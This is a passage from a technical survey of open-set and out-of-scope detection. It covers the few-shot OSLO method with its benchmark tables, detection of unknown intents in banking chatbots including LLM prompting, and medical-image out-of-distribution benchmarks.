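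$$\max_{c,\,z,\,\xi}\;\sum_{i\in S\cup Q}\xi_i\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_{ik}\log p(x_i,k)\;+\;\sum_{i\in Q}\big[\lambda_z H(z_i)+\lambda_\xi H(\xi_i)\big]$$

For support examples, OSLO fixes $\xi_i = 1$ and sets $z_i$ to the known label, so the labelled examples always count in full and can't change class.

The second sum penalizes overconfidence. $H$ is entropy, which is largest when a query's shares are equal or its score is one half, and the constants $\lambda_z$ and $\lambda_\xi$ set the strength of the penalty. Without the entropy of $\xi_i$, the objective would be linear in each score, so every score would go to 0 or 1. If $\log p$ is minus half the squared distance, they would all go to 0 and the batch would have no effect.

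OSLO alternates three updates. The first sets the score of each query, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$:

$$\xi_i \leftarrow \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda_\xi}\sum_{k} z_{ik}\log p(x_i,k)\Big)$$

A query close to the class it currently belongs to gets a high score, and one far from it gets a low score. The second update assigns the query to classes:

$$z_{ik} \leftarrow \frac{\exp\big(\tfrac{\xi_i}{\lambda_z}\log p(x_i,k)\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\tfrac{\xi_i}{\lambda_z}\log p(x_i,j)\big)}$$

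A score near zero flattens these shares, so a suspected outlier belongs about equally to every class. The third update moves the prototypes to a weighted average:

$$c_k \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{i\in S\cup Q}\xi_i z_{ik} f(x_i)}{\sum_{i\in S\cup Q}\xi_i z_{ik}}$$

Each formula maximizes the objective over one set of variables while the others stay fixed, so the objective never decreases, though the procedure may stop at a local maximum. The final value of $1-\xi_i$ is the score for detecting unknown classes.

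On the line, if both constants are 1 and the logarithm is again minus half the squared distance, a reading of −2 scores 0.5 and a reading of 2 scores 0.0003. After the first round, the prototype of class −2 is still within 0.1 of its starting point, whereas the simple method moved it to 1.6. The maximum score here is 0.5, so a query counts at most half as much as a labelled specimen. This maximum depends on the constant factor in $p$, which the Gaussian formula above does not specify.

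### Results with half the batch unknown

Boudiaf and colleagues tested OSLO on miniImageNet and on tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark with 608 classes, using a ResNet-12 encoder. Each episode had five known classes with one or five examples each. Each batch contained 150 queries, 15 from each known class and 15 from each of five unknown classes. They tuned every method's settings on the validation classes of miniImageNet and kept them fixed elsewhere.

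The table gives accuracy on known queries and AUROC, both as percentages. k-NN scores a query by its distance to the nearest support examples. SimpleShot is a nearest-prototype classifier, OpenMax adds an "unknown" output, and SnaTCHer tests how a learned transformation responds when the query replaces a prototype. TANE and its figures come from *Task Adaptive Negative Envision for Few Shot Open Set Recognition*. Only the last three methods in the table use the batch.

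| Method | mini, 1 example: accuracy | AUROC | mini, 5 examples: accuracy | AUROC | tiered, 5 examples: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | – | 70.9 | – | 76.2 | – | 80.2 |
| SimpleShot | 65.9 | 65.0 | 81.7 | 70.6 | 84.9 | 77.4 |
| OpenMax | 65.9 | 71.3 | 82.2 | 77.4 | 85.8 | 77.9 |
| SnaTCHer | 67.2 | 70.1 | 82.0 | 76.6 | 84.0 | 81.9 |
| TANE | 68.1 | 72.4 | 83.1 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 81.5 |
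| LaplacianShot | 70.6 | 53.1 | 82.9 | 57.2 | 86.2 | 63.8 |
| TIM | 67.5 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 67.2 | 85.7 | 74.7 |
| OSLO | **71.7** | **74.9** | **83.4** | **82.6** | **86.4** | **86.9** |

LaplacianShot and TIM assume that every query belongs to a known class. Both still label known queries more accurately than SimpleShot, so the unknown half of the batch harms accuracy less than the example on the line might suggest. However, they are much worse at detecting unknown queries. With five examples on miniImageNet, LaplacianShot's accuracy is about one point higher than SimpleShot's, but its AUROC is 13 points lower.

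In *Model-Agnostic Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues (2022) traced the problem in TIM to its training objective, which rewards a confident label for every query in the batch. Unknown queries typically start with probabilities in the range where this objective changes them fastest. The classifier's confidence on these queries rises towards its confidence on known ones, so the highest softmax probability no longer helps tell them apart.

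OSLO's advantage is mainly in detecting unknown queries. With five examples, its lead in accuracy over the next method is smaller than the error margin on both datasets, while its AUROC is 2.7 points higher on miniImageNet and 5.0 points higher on tieredImageNet. Even so, on miniImageNet, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the unknown queries gives a precision of 67%, so in a batch with 75 known and 75 unknown queries, it would also reject about 33 of the known ones.

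With one example per class on miniImageNet, OSLO's initial scores have an AUROC of 71.8. Optimising the full objective over the batch raises this to 74.9, but optimising it without the latent scores lowers it to 65.0. So when every query is treated as belonging to a known class, learning from the batch can reduce AUROC by about twice as much as the full method increases it.

Boudiaf and colleagues also tested an encoder trained on tieredImageNet on images of birds, aircraft and fungi. They compared OSLO with SimpleShot for labelling plus k-NN for detection. Averaged over these three transfers and the two standard benchmarks, OSLO beat the combination by 4.1 points in both accuracy and AUROC with one example per class. With five examples, it was 7.1 points better at detection but 0.9 points worse at labelling queries from known classes. A user with five examples per class and an unfamiliar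 kind of image might therefore do better to use OSLO only to detect unknowns and SimpleShot to assign the labels.

### How badly unseen classes overlap

OSLO's Gaussian model needs each class to form a reasonably separate cluster. The paper's supplement measures whether this holds for classes the encoder wasn't trained on. For an image outside class $k$, the imposture factor is the share of the class's own images that lie farther from the class centre than that image does. For each class, the average over all outside images equals one minus the AUROC of a detector that uses distance to the centre. The mean imposture factor also averages over classes, and it is zero if every class's own images are closer to its centre than any outside image is.

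| Encoder and data | Classes used in training | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12, miniImageNet | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-12, tieredImageNet | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet to Aircraft | 0.3% | 21.6% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet to Aircraft | 0.1% | 18.1% |
| MLP-Mixer, ImageNet to Aircraft | 0.3% | 17.3% |

On miniImageNet, examples from outside a class fall among its members about six times as often when the class is new as when it was used in training. The aircraft figures reflect two effects, because aircraft models are new to the encoder and also resemble each other more than ordinary ImageNet classes do. The vision transformer separates its training classes best but separates aircraft no better than the MLP-Mixer does, so how well an encoder separates its training classes is a poor guide to how it will handle new data.

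These figures use centres computed from whole datasets. A few-shot detector has to estimate each centre from one or five images, and an unknown query can fall near any of five known classes instead of one. Even with perfect centres, the vision transformer's score for a single aircraft class corresponds to an AUROC of about 82. Better query weights can't remove overlap that is already in the features.

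### Batch size and the share of unknown queries

The OSLO paper varies the batch from one to thirty queries per known class, with equal numbers of known and unknown queries. OSLO was the only transductive method whose detection improved as the batch grew. With one query per class, it performed similarly to SimpleShot combined with k-NN, so a user who receives images a few at a time gains little from OSLO.

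The supplement also includes a test that draws 75 unknown-class queries from all the remaining test classes, rather than 15 from each of five. OSLO's accuracy is higher in this test and its detection is worse, although it is still the best detector in the comparison. An archive with many rare unknown species would be closer to this test than to the main one.

In both tests, half of the queries are unknown. Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues (2024), in *EOL*, varied this proportion, making 20%, 50% or 80% of 150 miniImageNet queries unknown, with five examples per known class. OSLO's AUROC averaged 80.6 over these mixtures, compared with 82.6 in the balanced test. k-NN scored 76.2 in both cases, as expected of a method that scores each query separately.

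EOL builds on OSTIM, which Boudiaf's team proposed in 2022. OSTIM adds an "unknown" class whose prototype points away from the average of the known ones. Part of its objective favours spreading queries evenly across all the classes, which with five known classes would make one query in six unknown. EOL replaces this even split with an adjustable setting $b$ for the expected share of unknowns, and also recalibrates the class scores for each batch. In the balanced test, EOL reached an AUROC of 87.2, ahead of OSLO and of OSTIM, which reached 83.8.

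That lead depends heavily on the share of queries that are unknown. EOL's AUROC was 89.8 when 80% were unknown and 87.4 at 50%, but only 77.9 at 20%, less than two points above k-NN. The best values of $b$ were about 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively, so the user needs a rough idea of the share in advance. As in the four-species example, the user can't work it out from unlabelled queries alone.

All these results are averages over batches, so they don't show whether one image's label would change if different images accompanied it. *Beyond Full-Context Accuracy* (2026), a paper on matching brain recordings to pictures, notes that earlier studies mostly vary distributions or settings and don't repeatedly test the same target with controlled changes to its companions. The OSLO experiments don't include such a test either.

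### When the whole batch comes from a shifted source

OSLO's transfer tests vary how the encoder's training data relates to the task, but the support examples and queries always come from the same dataset. No test covers the case where a laboratory labels images from one microscope and then sorts an archive of images from another.

The line suggests that the latent score would give more weight to the wrong specimens. After a drift of +3, class −6 lies close to the prototype of class −2, and the real class −2 has moved away from it. In OSLO's first round, with the same constants as before, specimens of class −6 get about six times the weight of those of class −2, and most of the class −6 specimens count towards class −2. OSLO subtracts the average of all support examples and queries from every feature vector before it starts, but this shifts the support examples and the queries by the same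 amount, so the gap between them remains.

In *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation* (2021), Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues tested classifiers on queries that all came from known classes but were corrupted differently from the support images. For instance, the support images might have added noise and the queries altered contrast. With five examples per class on miniImageNet, a Prototypical Network labelled 47.6% of queries correctly. Two existing transductive methods scored 51.3% and 27.2%, the latter not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

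Their method, Transported Prototypes, uses optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the least total movement. It moves the support examples onto the queries and computes the prototypes from the moved examples. This raised accuracy under a shift to 59.9%, compared with 75.2% for the same method without one. On the line, if the batch contains only the two known species and has drifted by +3, transport correctly moves the prototypes from −6 and −2 to about −3 and 1.

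If the instrument hasn't drifted but half the batch is unknown, the same procedure moves the prototypes to about −4 and 4. It then labels class −2 specimens as −6 and both unknown species as −2. Bennequin and colleagues' tests contain no unknown classes, and OSLO's tests contain no shift between support and queries, so neither set of results covers an archive with both problems.

*Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation* (Pereira, dos Santos and Najman, 2026) describes FOSSeL, a method for hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of wavelengths per pixel. FOSSeL avoids part of this problem because a user labels a few pixels in the same image that the system has to sort. The encoder trains on all the image's pixels without using labels. The system then groups neighbouring pixels into small regions, spreads the labels between regions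 that are similar and close together, and marks pixels outside the known classes as unknown.

FOSSeL matched or beat fully supervised methods on three datasets. Its encoder, unlike OSLO's, has trained on the unknown classes, though without their labels. The labelled pixels come from the image itself, so a different sensor or a hazier day affects both them and the queries. A laboratory could take the same precaution by labelling a few images from every new archive before sorting the rest.

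## Requests to a chatbot: unknown intents inside and outside its domain

None of the few-shot experiments so far gave the same classifier both kinds of unknown input. Research on chatbots has done this, because customers send both. Before a bank's chatbot can act on a request, it has to identify what the customer wants, a step called intent classification. Each intent is a class, such as "pay a bill" or "report fraud", for which the developer supplies a few example requests. Some customers ask for a banking service that no intent covers, such as freezing an account, and others ask about something unrelated to banking, such as the weather.

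The request to freeze an account corresponds to the Labrador in the dog example, and the weather question corresponds to the digit. Zhang and colleagues call the account request in-domain and the weather question out-of-domain. Medical images can be divided in the same way.

### Two requests through a word-counting classifier

A small invented example shows why the banking request is harder to reject. Suppose the encoder only counts words, and the assistant knows two intents from two examples each. The examples for "bill amount" are "how much is my water bill" and "how much is my phone bill". Those for "report fraud" are "someone stole my card" and "there is a charge I did not make". Like a Prototypical Network, the classifier averages the examples of each intent. It then compares a request with each prototype $c_k$ by cosine similarity:

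$$\cos(x, c_k) = \frac{f(x)\cdot c_k}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert c_k\rVert}$$

The similarity is 0 if the request shares no words with the examples. The "bill amount" prototype has a 1 for each of "how", "much", "is", "my" and "bill", and 0.5 each for "water" and "phone". The request "when is my water bill due" shares four of these words, so its similarity to the prototype is $3.5/(\sqrt6\,\sqrt{5.5}) \approx 0.61$.

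| Request | Right answer | Similarity to "bill amount" | Similarity to "report fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do I owe for gas | Bill amount | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| When is my water bill due | Reject | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Will it rain in Paris tomorrow | Reject | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.2 accepts the gas question and rejects the one about rain. It also accepts the due-date question, so the chatbot tells the customer how much to pay instead of when. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because any value that rejects the due-date question also rejects the gas question.

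A modern encoder would do better on the gas question, since it has learned that "owe" and "bill" are related. But it has also learned that due dates and amounts both concern bills, which keeps the unknown request close to the known ones. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) similarly explains that near unknowns are hard to detect in text because they share surface form with known requests and differ only in fine details of meaning.

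### The same classifiers tested on both kinds

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference with five early pretrained language models: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and ToD-BERT. They trained each on five or ten examples per known intent, with no unknown requests. Each model rejected a request if its highest softmax probability fell below a threshold.

The known intents came from two datasets, CLINC and BANKING77. CLINC has ten domains with 15 intents each, and the study used the "Banking" and "Credit cards" domains. In each domain, the researchers held out five intents, choosing ones that resembled some of the ten they kept. For example, they held out "bill due" and kept "bill balance". BANKING77 has 77 intents, all about banking, and the researchers held out 27 at random.

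The out-of-domain requests came from a set already included in CLINC. Of the 100 that were checked, four were related to banking and none to credit cards.

The table shows the results for RoBERTa, generally the best of the five models, with five examples per intent. All figures are percentages. The share of known requests rejected is calculated from the paper's precision figures and test set sizes, as the paper does not report it.

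| Known intents | Unknown requests | Known requests labelled correctly | Known requests rejected | Unknown requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC Banking | In-domain | 83.8 | 15 | 78.4 |
| CLINC Banking | Out-of-domain | 83.8 | 15 | 97.0 |
| CLINC Credit cards | In-domain | 64.5 | 35 | 86.8 |
| CLINC Credit cards | Out-of-domain | 81.2 | 18 | 96.7 |
| BANKING77 | In-domain | 43.0 | 52 | 83.1 |
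| BANKING77 | Out-of-domain | 62.1 | 21 | 93.9 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because the classifier treats known requests the same way in both. It accepts 3% of unknown requests from outside its domain and 22% of those from inside it.

In the other rows, the researchers set a different threshold for each kind of unknown request, chosen to maximise the sum of known requests labelled correctly and unknown requests rejected. On BANKING77, the threshold that rejected 83% of the in-domain unknowns also rejected about half of the known requests. The researchers didn't pick these held-out intents for their resemblance to the known ones, so the difficulty doesn't come only from the deliberately confusing choices in CLINC.

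A bank could expect worse results than these. The threshold for in-domain unknowns was tuned on other requests from the same held-out intents used in the test, and a bank has no examples of intents it hasn't thought of. If it tuned the threshold on out-of-domain requests instead, such as weather questions, it would probably choose one that lets more in-domain unknowns through.

The paper's precision figures make the difference between the in-domain and out-of-domain tests look larger than it is. On CLINC Banking, 79% of the requests rejected in the in-domain test were really unknown, against 93% in the out-of-domain test. But the in-domain test had 350 unknown requests and the out-of-domain test had 1,000. With 350 in both, the out-of-domain figure would be about 82%.

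Ten examples per intent helped most on BANKING77, where RoBERTa labelled 59.7% of known requests correctly in the in-domain test. It rejected 79.1% of the unknown requests, but also about a third of the known ones. Training RoBERTa on all the available examples had a drawback, since its confidence on in-domain unknowns rose.

To test whether shared words caused the mistakes, Zhang and colleagues took the pairs of intents that RoBERTa confused most often and hid the five words that each pair shared most. Most of the confusions remained. For example, RoBERTa still labelled a request about when to pay a water bill as "bill balance", with a confidence of 0.84, after "bill", "pay", "need" and "know" were hidden. Shared vocabulary therefore doesn't fully explain the mistakes. The remaining words may still have suggested bills, or the classifier may be overconfident on any request, including one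 with half its words missing.

### Training a classifier to push other domains away

The 2019 method of Tan and colleagues addresses only one of the two kinds directly. It trains a Prototypical Network on many separate text-classification tasks. At each step it takes a known example from one task and a practice unknown from another. With $F$ for cosine similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the method adds two penalties to the usual classification loss:

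$$\max\big[0,\ \max_k F(x_{\text{out}}, c_k) - 0.4\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \max\big[0,\ 0.8 - F(x_{\text{in}}, c_{\text{true}})\big]$$

The first penalty pushes the practice unknown away from its nearest prototype until their similarity is at most 0.4. The second pulls the known example towards its own prototype until their similarity is at least 0.8. Without the second penalty, the network could reduce the first by lowering all its similarities, including those of known examples.

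One test used Amazon reviews. Each product category was a task with two classes, positive and negative, and the unknowns were reviews from other categories. This tests only out-of-domain detection, because the two classes cover every review in a category and leave no in-domain unknowns. A review from another category also fits one of the two classes, so its product category is the only reason to reject it.

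Tan and colleagues scored the detectors by equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the share of unknown inputs accepted equals the share of known inputs rejected. Guessing gives 50%. With 100 examples per class, an ordinary Prototypical Network had an error rate of 46.5%, and the new training reduced it to 24.0%. Results were similar with five examples per class, where the error fell from 46.4% to 25.1%.

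On real chatbot requests, the same training reduced the error only from 26.9% to 24.1%. Human annotators had marked 29% of those requests as unknown, without separating in-domain unknowns from out-of-domain ones. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to training tasks that came from similar businesses. If two tasks come from different banks, for example, pushing the second bank's requests away from the first bank's intents may teach the network to reject requests it should accept.

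The unknown examples used in training probably determine which kind of unknown intent a detector learns to find. Training on out-of-domain examples, such as weather questions, doesn't require a network to separate "bill due" from "bill balance". *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) instead makes its unknown examples from in-domain requests. It trains a language model to answer "out of scope" when the list of candidate intents leaves out the right one.

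### Large language models with an "unknown" option

A large language model can classify requests without such training. The developer lists the intents in the prompt, adds a few examples of each, and tells the model to answer "unknown" if none fits.

Early results with ChatGPT were poor. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, tested the GPT-3.5 version on BANKING77 with half the intents known and no examples. It rejected 22% of unknown requests, while a smaller model trained on the full dataset rejected 78%. In a few-shot test with five examples per intent, ChatGPT rejected 89% of unknown requests when there were five known intents, but only 33% when there were forty. With forty known intents and only one example of each, it rejected 46%.

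*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) reports a similar weakness in seven models from Anthropic and Mistral, which on average rejected between 25% and 64% of unknown requests.

More recent models do much better. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o half of each dataset's intents as known intents, plus a "fallback" option. They also tested a two-step method in which a small classifier picks the most likely intent, then GPT-4o sees examples of only that intent and decides whether the request belongs to it. The table gives the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on known intents and the percentage of unknown requests rejected. The insurance data came from a working system and had about five examples per intent.

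| Method | BANKING77: known F1 | Unknown rejected | CLINC: known F1 | Unknown rejected | Insurance: known F1 | Unknown rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent names only | 77.2 | 66.0 | 88.5 | 82.9 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Up to 10 examples per intent | 90.6 | 54.9 | 94.8 | 87.1 | 91.1 | 70.7 |
| Two-step, balanced prompt | 93.0 | 62.7 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Two-step, sceptical prompt | 89.7 | 84.0 | 90.5 | 99.4 | 82.3 | 85.6 |

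Adding examples makes GPT-4o much better at labelling known requests, but on BANKING77 and the insurance data it also makes the model accept more unknown ones. Perhaps the examples give it more ways to find a match.

The unknowns in all three datasets are held-out intents, so none of these figures measures how GPT-4o handles out-of-domain requests such as weather questions. CLINC covers ten domains, but a random half of its intents will normally include some from each, so most unknown requests still share a domain with known intents. CLINC's higher scores probably reflect intents that are easier to tell apart. Sali and Toraman also attribute BANKING77's lower scores partly to mislabelled and ambiguous examples.

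Open-weight models were weaker in *Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026), which tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each model was given the five labelled requests most similar to each query and told to answer "unknown" if unsure. By majority vote, the models labelled 93% of known requests correctly but caught only 42% of the unknown ones, which again came from held-out intents. Three conventional few-shot classifiers caught 38%. The two groups often caught different requests, and 61% of the unknowns were caught by at least one group. Sending a request to a human when the groups disagree would therefore catch some unknowns that either group alone would miss.

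The newest of these models dates from early 2025 and is much less capable than the best ones now in use, so current error rates are probably lower.

### Whether "none of these" helps

How often models choose "none of the above" depends on the other options. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions about images. In 30% of them, the right class was missing and the correct answer was "none of the above". When the listed classes were plausible, most models picked a wrong one. When the wrong options came from unrelated datasets, nearly every model chose "none of the above" more often, even when the right answer was listed. The option thus works best for inputs that clearly don't belong to any listed class, and a model that chooses it more often isn't necessarily better at noticing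 that the answer is missing.

Models can also overuse an "Other" option. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), language models sorted Bengali social media posts by topic and put far too many in "Other", including posts that people had labeled as technology or education.

Asking a model separately whether a request is unknown seems to work better than adding "unknown" to a long list of intents. In Sali and Toraman's two-step tests on BANKING77, a more sceptical prompt raised the share of unknowns rejected from 63% to 84%, but lowered F1 on known intents by about three points. Grote and colleagues found that asking directly whether a request was an outlier caught more unknowns than the instruction "if unsure, answer unknown", but also raised more false alarms. Arora and colleagues removed the "unknown" option from the prompt. Their system let the model choose a known intent, then compared the model's internal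 representation of the request with those of that intent's examples. This improved the detection of unknown requests by more than 5% for the small model Mistral-7B.

### Known requests in unfamiliar words

Known requests in new words are a third kind of input, and they show what a detector responds to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, applied several detectors to the internal features of language models. They had far more than a handful of known examples, so the covariance problem from the few-shot tests was much less severe. They set each threshold using only known requests, and in a control test on fresh known inputs, both detectors in the table rejected about 5%. The table gives the percentage of requests rejected.

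| Requests | Right response | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking requests to a travel assistant | Reject | 92 | 67 |
| Held-out intents in BANKING77 | Reject | 18 | 9 |
| Paraphrases of known BANKING77 requests | Accept | 100 | 73 |

The Mahalanobis detector rejected every paraphrase and accepted most of the requests with an unknown intent. In the dog collection, it would reject the infrared image of a Newfoundland and accept the Labrador. A bank that used it would refuse requests because of their wording and try to answer requests for services it doesn't offer.

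The paraphrases came from another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, so the detector may have responded to a machine's writing style. Requests reworded by customers might trigger it less often.

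## Medical images: wrong kind of image, wrong acquisition and unseen disease

Most medical image classifiers learn from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, so they aren't few-shot classifiers. They are still relevant because researchers have tested them on unseen diseases separately from other unsuitable images. If a detector misses unseen diseases even when it has plenty of labelled examples, a shortage of examples can't be the only reason few-shot detectors miss them.

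The dog collection examples have close counterparts in medical imaging. A wrist X-ray sent to a chest X-ray classifier is like the handwritten digit. A familiar disease recorded by a new scanner is like the infrared Newfoundland, and an unfamiliar disease recorded by the usual scanner is like the Labrador. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) list seven things that can change between training and use: the imaging technique, the body part, the view, the image quality, the acquisition protocol, the patient group, and the disease or other target. An image is OOS if only the last has changed.

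### Four chest findings left out of training

In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) divide unsuitable images into three "use-cases". The first covers images unrelated to the task, such as photographs or X-rays of the wrong body part. The second covers images acquired or prepared incorrectly, for example with the wrong view or poor contrast. The third covers correctly acquired images of something missing from the training data, such as a disease.

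They ran four evaluations, each with its own classifier. The two on chest X-rays used 14 findings, of which the classifier learned ten. The other four were an enlarged heart, a nodule, a mass and a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and X-rays showing them served as the unseen diseases.

| Known images | Incorrectly acquired images | Unseen disease | Is the unseen disease from the same dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
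| Frontal chest X-rays (NIH) | Other views and children's X-rays (PadChest) | Four held-out findings | Yes |
| Lateral chest X-rays (PadChest) | Other views and children's X-rays (PadChest) | Four held-out findings | Yes |
| Retinal photographs, for diabetic eye disease | Poor-quality retinal photographs | Photographs for glaucoma | No |
| Lymph-node slides, for cancer | Slides of other tissues | None available | – |

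Only the chest evaluations test OOS detection as defined for few-shot classifiers. In the retinal evaluation, the glaucoma photographs come from another dataset, so a detector could reject them because of the camera rather than the disease.

Some of the detectors compared raw pixels. Others computed scores from the classifier's outputs or features, including softmax, ODIN and Mahalanobis scores. A third group used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on known images should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly.

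Cao and colleagues used some unsuitable images to train each detector or set its threshold, then tested it on different kinds. In the chest evaluations, they used one held-out finding for tuning and the other three for testing. For instance, a detector might be tuned on enlarged hearts and tested on nodules, masses and collapsed lungs. Half the test images were known, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

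Many methods handled unrelated and incorrectly acquired images well in the chest and retinal evaluations. On unseen chest disease, none did significantly better than guessing in either evaluation. With ten repeated trials, this doesn't prove the scores contained no information. But when Cao and colleagues plotted the autoencoder features, images of unseen diseases were thoroughly mixed with the known images, while the other two kinds of image were easy to separate.

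Low resolution may be part of the problem. The autoencoders received 64 by 64 pixel images. If a chest X-ray covers about 40 centimetres, each pixel spans about 6 millimetres, and a nodule one centimetre across is less than two pixels wide. The classifier's features have a different weakness, which Li and colleagues found with dogs and cats. A network trained to recognise ten findings may not learn the features needed to represent an eleventh, because its training doesn't specifically require them.

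Chest X-rays also complicate the definition of an unknown input because one image can show several findings. For example, a patient may have both a collapsed lung and fluid around it when only fluid is one of the classifier's classes. The answer "fluid" would then be correct but incomplete, and rejecting the image would discard a correct finding.

Air around a collapsed lung looks dark on an X-ray, as do the overinflated lungs of emphysema, which is one of the ten known findings. The classifier might therefore report emphysema, a chronic disease, when the patient has a collapsed lung and needs urgent treatment. A detector that does no better than guessing would accept such X-rays as often as ordinary ones, so a threshold that accepts 90% of known images would let the wrong diagnosis through 90% of the time.

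### How a pooled score hides the failure

A single score for all unsuitable images would have concealed this result. If a test mixes several groups of unknown images, and group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of them, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_g w_g\,\text{AUROC}_g$$

because a random unknown image comes from group $g$ with probability $w_g$.

The frontal chest evaluation has 14 groups of unrelated images, four groups of incorrectly acquired images and four groups of images with unseen findings. Suppose a detector's AUROC is 1.00 on the unrelated images, 0.95 on the incorrectly acquired ones and 0.50 on those with unseen findings. If every group has the same number of images, the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Raising the AUROC on unseen findings from 0.50 to 0.80 would raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.05.

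Cao and colleagues report results for the three use-cases separately, but they also average over all the evaluations to recommend a default method. This method is a simple binary classifier that uses the original network's features to separate known images from examples of unsuitable ones. Every method performed close to chance on unseen chest disease, so those results hardly affect the ranking. The recommendation is therefore little help in choosing a method when unseen disease is the main concern.

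### OpenMIBOOD and its three categories

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that tests with everyday photographs have limited relevance to medicine. They built three benchmarks from 14 medical datasets and compared 24 detectors that work with an existing classifier without retraining it.

The first benchmark, MIDOG, uses small images of cells from tumours. Its classifier is trained on one kind of breast cancer slide and sorts the images into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither. In PhaKIR, the classifier identifies six surgical instruments, or their absence, in videos of gallbladder operations. Only OASIS-3 involves diagnosis in the usual sense, since its classifier separates brain MRI scans of cognitively normal people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease.

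Gutbrod and colleagues sort the test images into covariate-shifted known data, near-OOD and far-OOD. The covariate-shifted images show known classes under changed conditions, such as a different scanner or surgical smoke. Near-OOD images are related to the training data but differ enough that the classifier would probably be unreliable on them. Far-OOD images come from other medical applications, such as heart scans given to the brain classifier.

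A near-OOD image can belong to a class the classifier has already seen. The category includes CT scans of people from the MRI dataset, who have the same two possible diagnoses. These scans are near-OOD because CT shows brain tissue very differently from MRI.

The table gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100, for four of the detectors. MDSEns measures Mahalanobis distance at many layers of the network and combines the results. ViM combines the classifier's outputs with a measure of how far the features deviate from the directions in which known images vary. The other two use distance to the nearest training images and maximum softmax.

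| Benchmark | Test images | MDSEns | ViM | Nearest neighbours | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | Covariate-shifted | **99.2** | 59.7 | 58.0 | 53.4 |
| Tumour cells | Near-OOD | **91.8** | 62.7 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| Tumour cells | Far-OOD | **100** | 84.8 | 90.2 | 80.9 |
| Surgery | Covariate-shifted | 65.1 | **72.4** | 34.1 | 32.0 |
| Surgery | Near-OOD | **97.1** | 81.1 | 55.4 | 50.2 |
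| Surgery | Far-OOD | **98.5** | 55.3 | 37.8 | 32.5 |
| Brain MRI | Covariate-shifted | **100** | 98.8 | 98.8 | 37.0 |
| Brain MRI | Near-OOD | **99.5** | 98.4 | 97.7 | 53.5 |
| Brain MRI | Far-OOD | **100** | **100** | **100** | 78.5 |

Detectors that use the network's features do best. On near-OOD images, they average 66 for tumour cells, 71 for surgery and 92 for brain scans, compared with 56, 49 and 52 for detectors that use only the classifier's outputs.

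Several of the surgery scores are below 50, which is worse than guessing, and Gutbrod and colleagues show how this happens. The classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labelled an instrument in its own data as a grasper, but 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments in operations on pigs, which it had never encountered.

Some of the low far-OOD scores are less worrying. The benchmark counts images of bowel polyps as unfamiliar, and the classifier was also very confident that these contained no instrument. That answer was correct for 990 of the 1,000 images.

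### High scores for detecting the scanner

MDSEns has the best near-OOD average on every benchmark, but it seems to detect mostly changes in how images were made. The tumour-cell benchmark has seven near-OOD groups. Five differ from the training slides in scanner or staining procedure, and MDSEns averages 99.5 on them. The other two, a neuroendocrine tumour and a melanoma, have the same laboratory, scanner and staining procedure as the training slides, and the average falls to 72.6.

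| Test images | What differs from training | MDSEns | ViM | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer cells | Scanner | 98.6 | 59.0 | 51.7 |
| Neuroendocrine tumour cells | Tumour type | 71.5 | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| Melanoma cells | Tumour type | 73.8 | 50.7 | 53.7 |
| Sarcoma cells from dogs | Tumour type, species, scanner and laboratory | 99.0 | 61.8 | 54.1 |
| Brain MRI of known classes | Scanner | 100 | 97.6 | 54.5 |
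| Brain MRI with stroke damage | Condition and data source | 98.5 | 98.2 | 63.3 |

The three cell classes still apply to a new tumour type, because a dividing cell in a melanoma is still a dividing cell. So these two groups aren't OOS inputs for this classifier, but they show how poorly the detectors pick up a change in biology when the equipment stays the same. MDSEns was the best of the 24 detectors on both groups, and no other detector reached 65 on either.

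The benchmark's error rates show the difference more clearly. Its FPR@95 values for tumour cells must be the share of known images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues describe FPR@95 as the error when the detector accepts 95% of known images, but these values are whole multiples of 1/251, and the test has 251 known cells. With MDSEns, catching 95% of the neuroendocrine cells means rejecting 84% of the known cells, compared with only 2% for the dog sarcoma cells.

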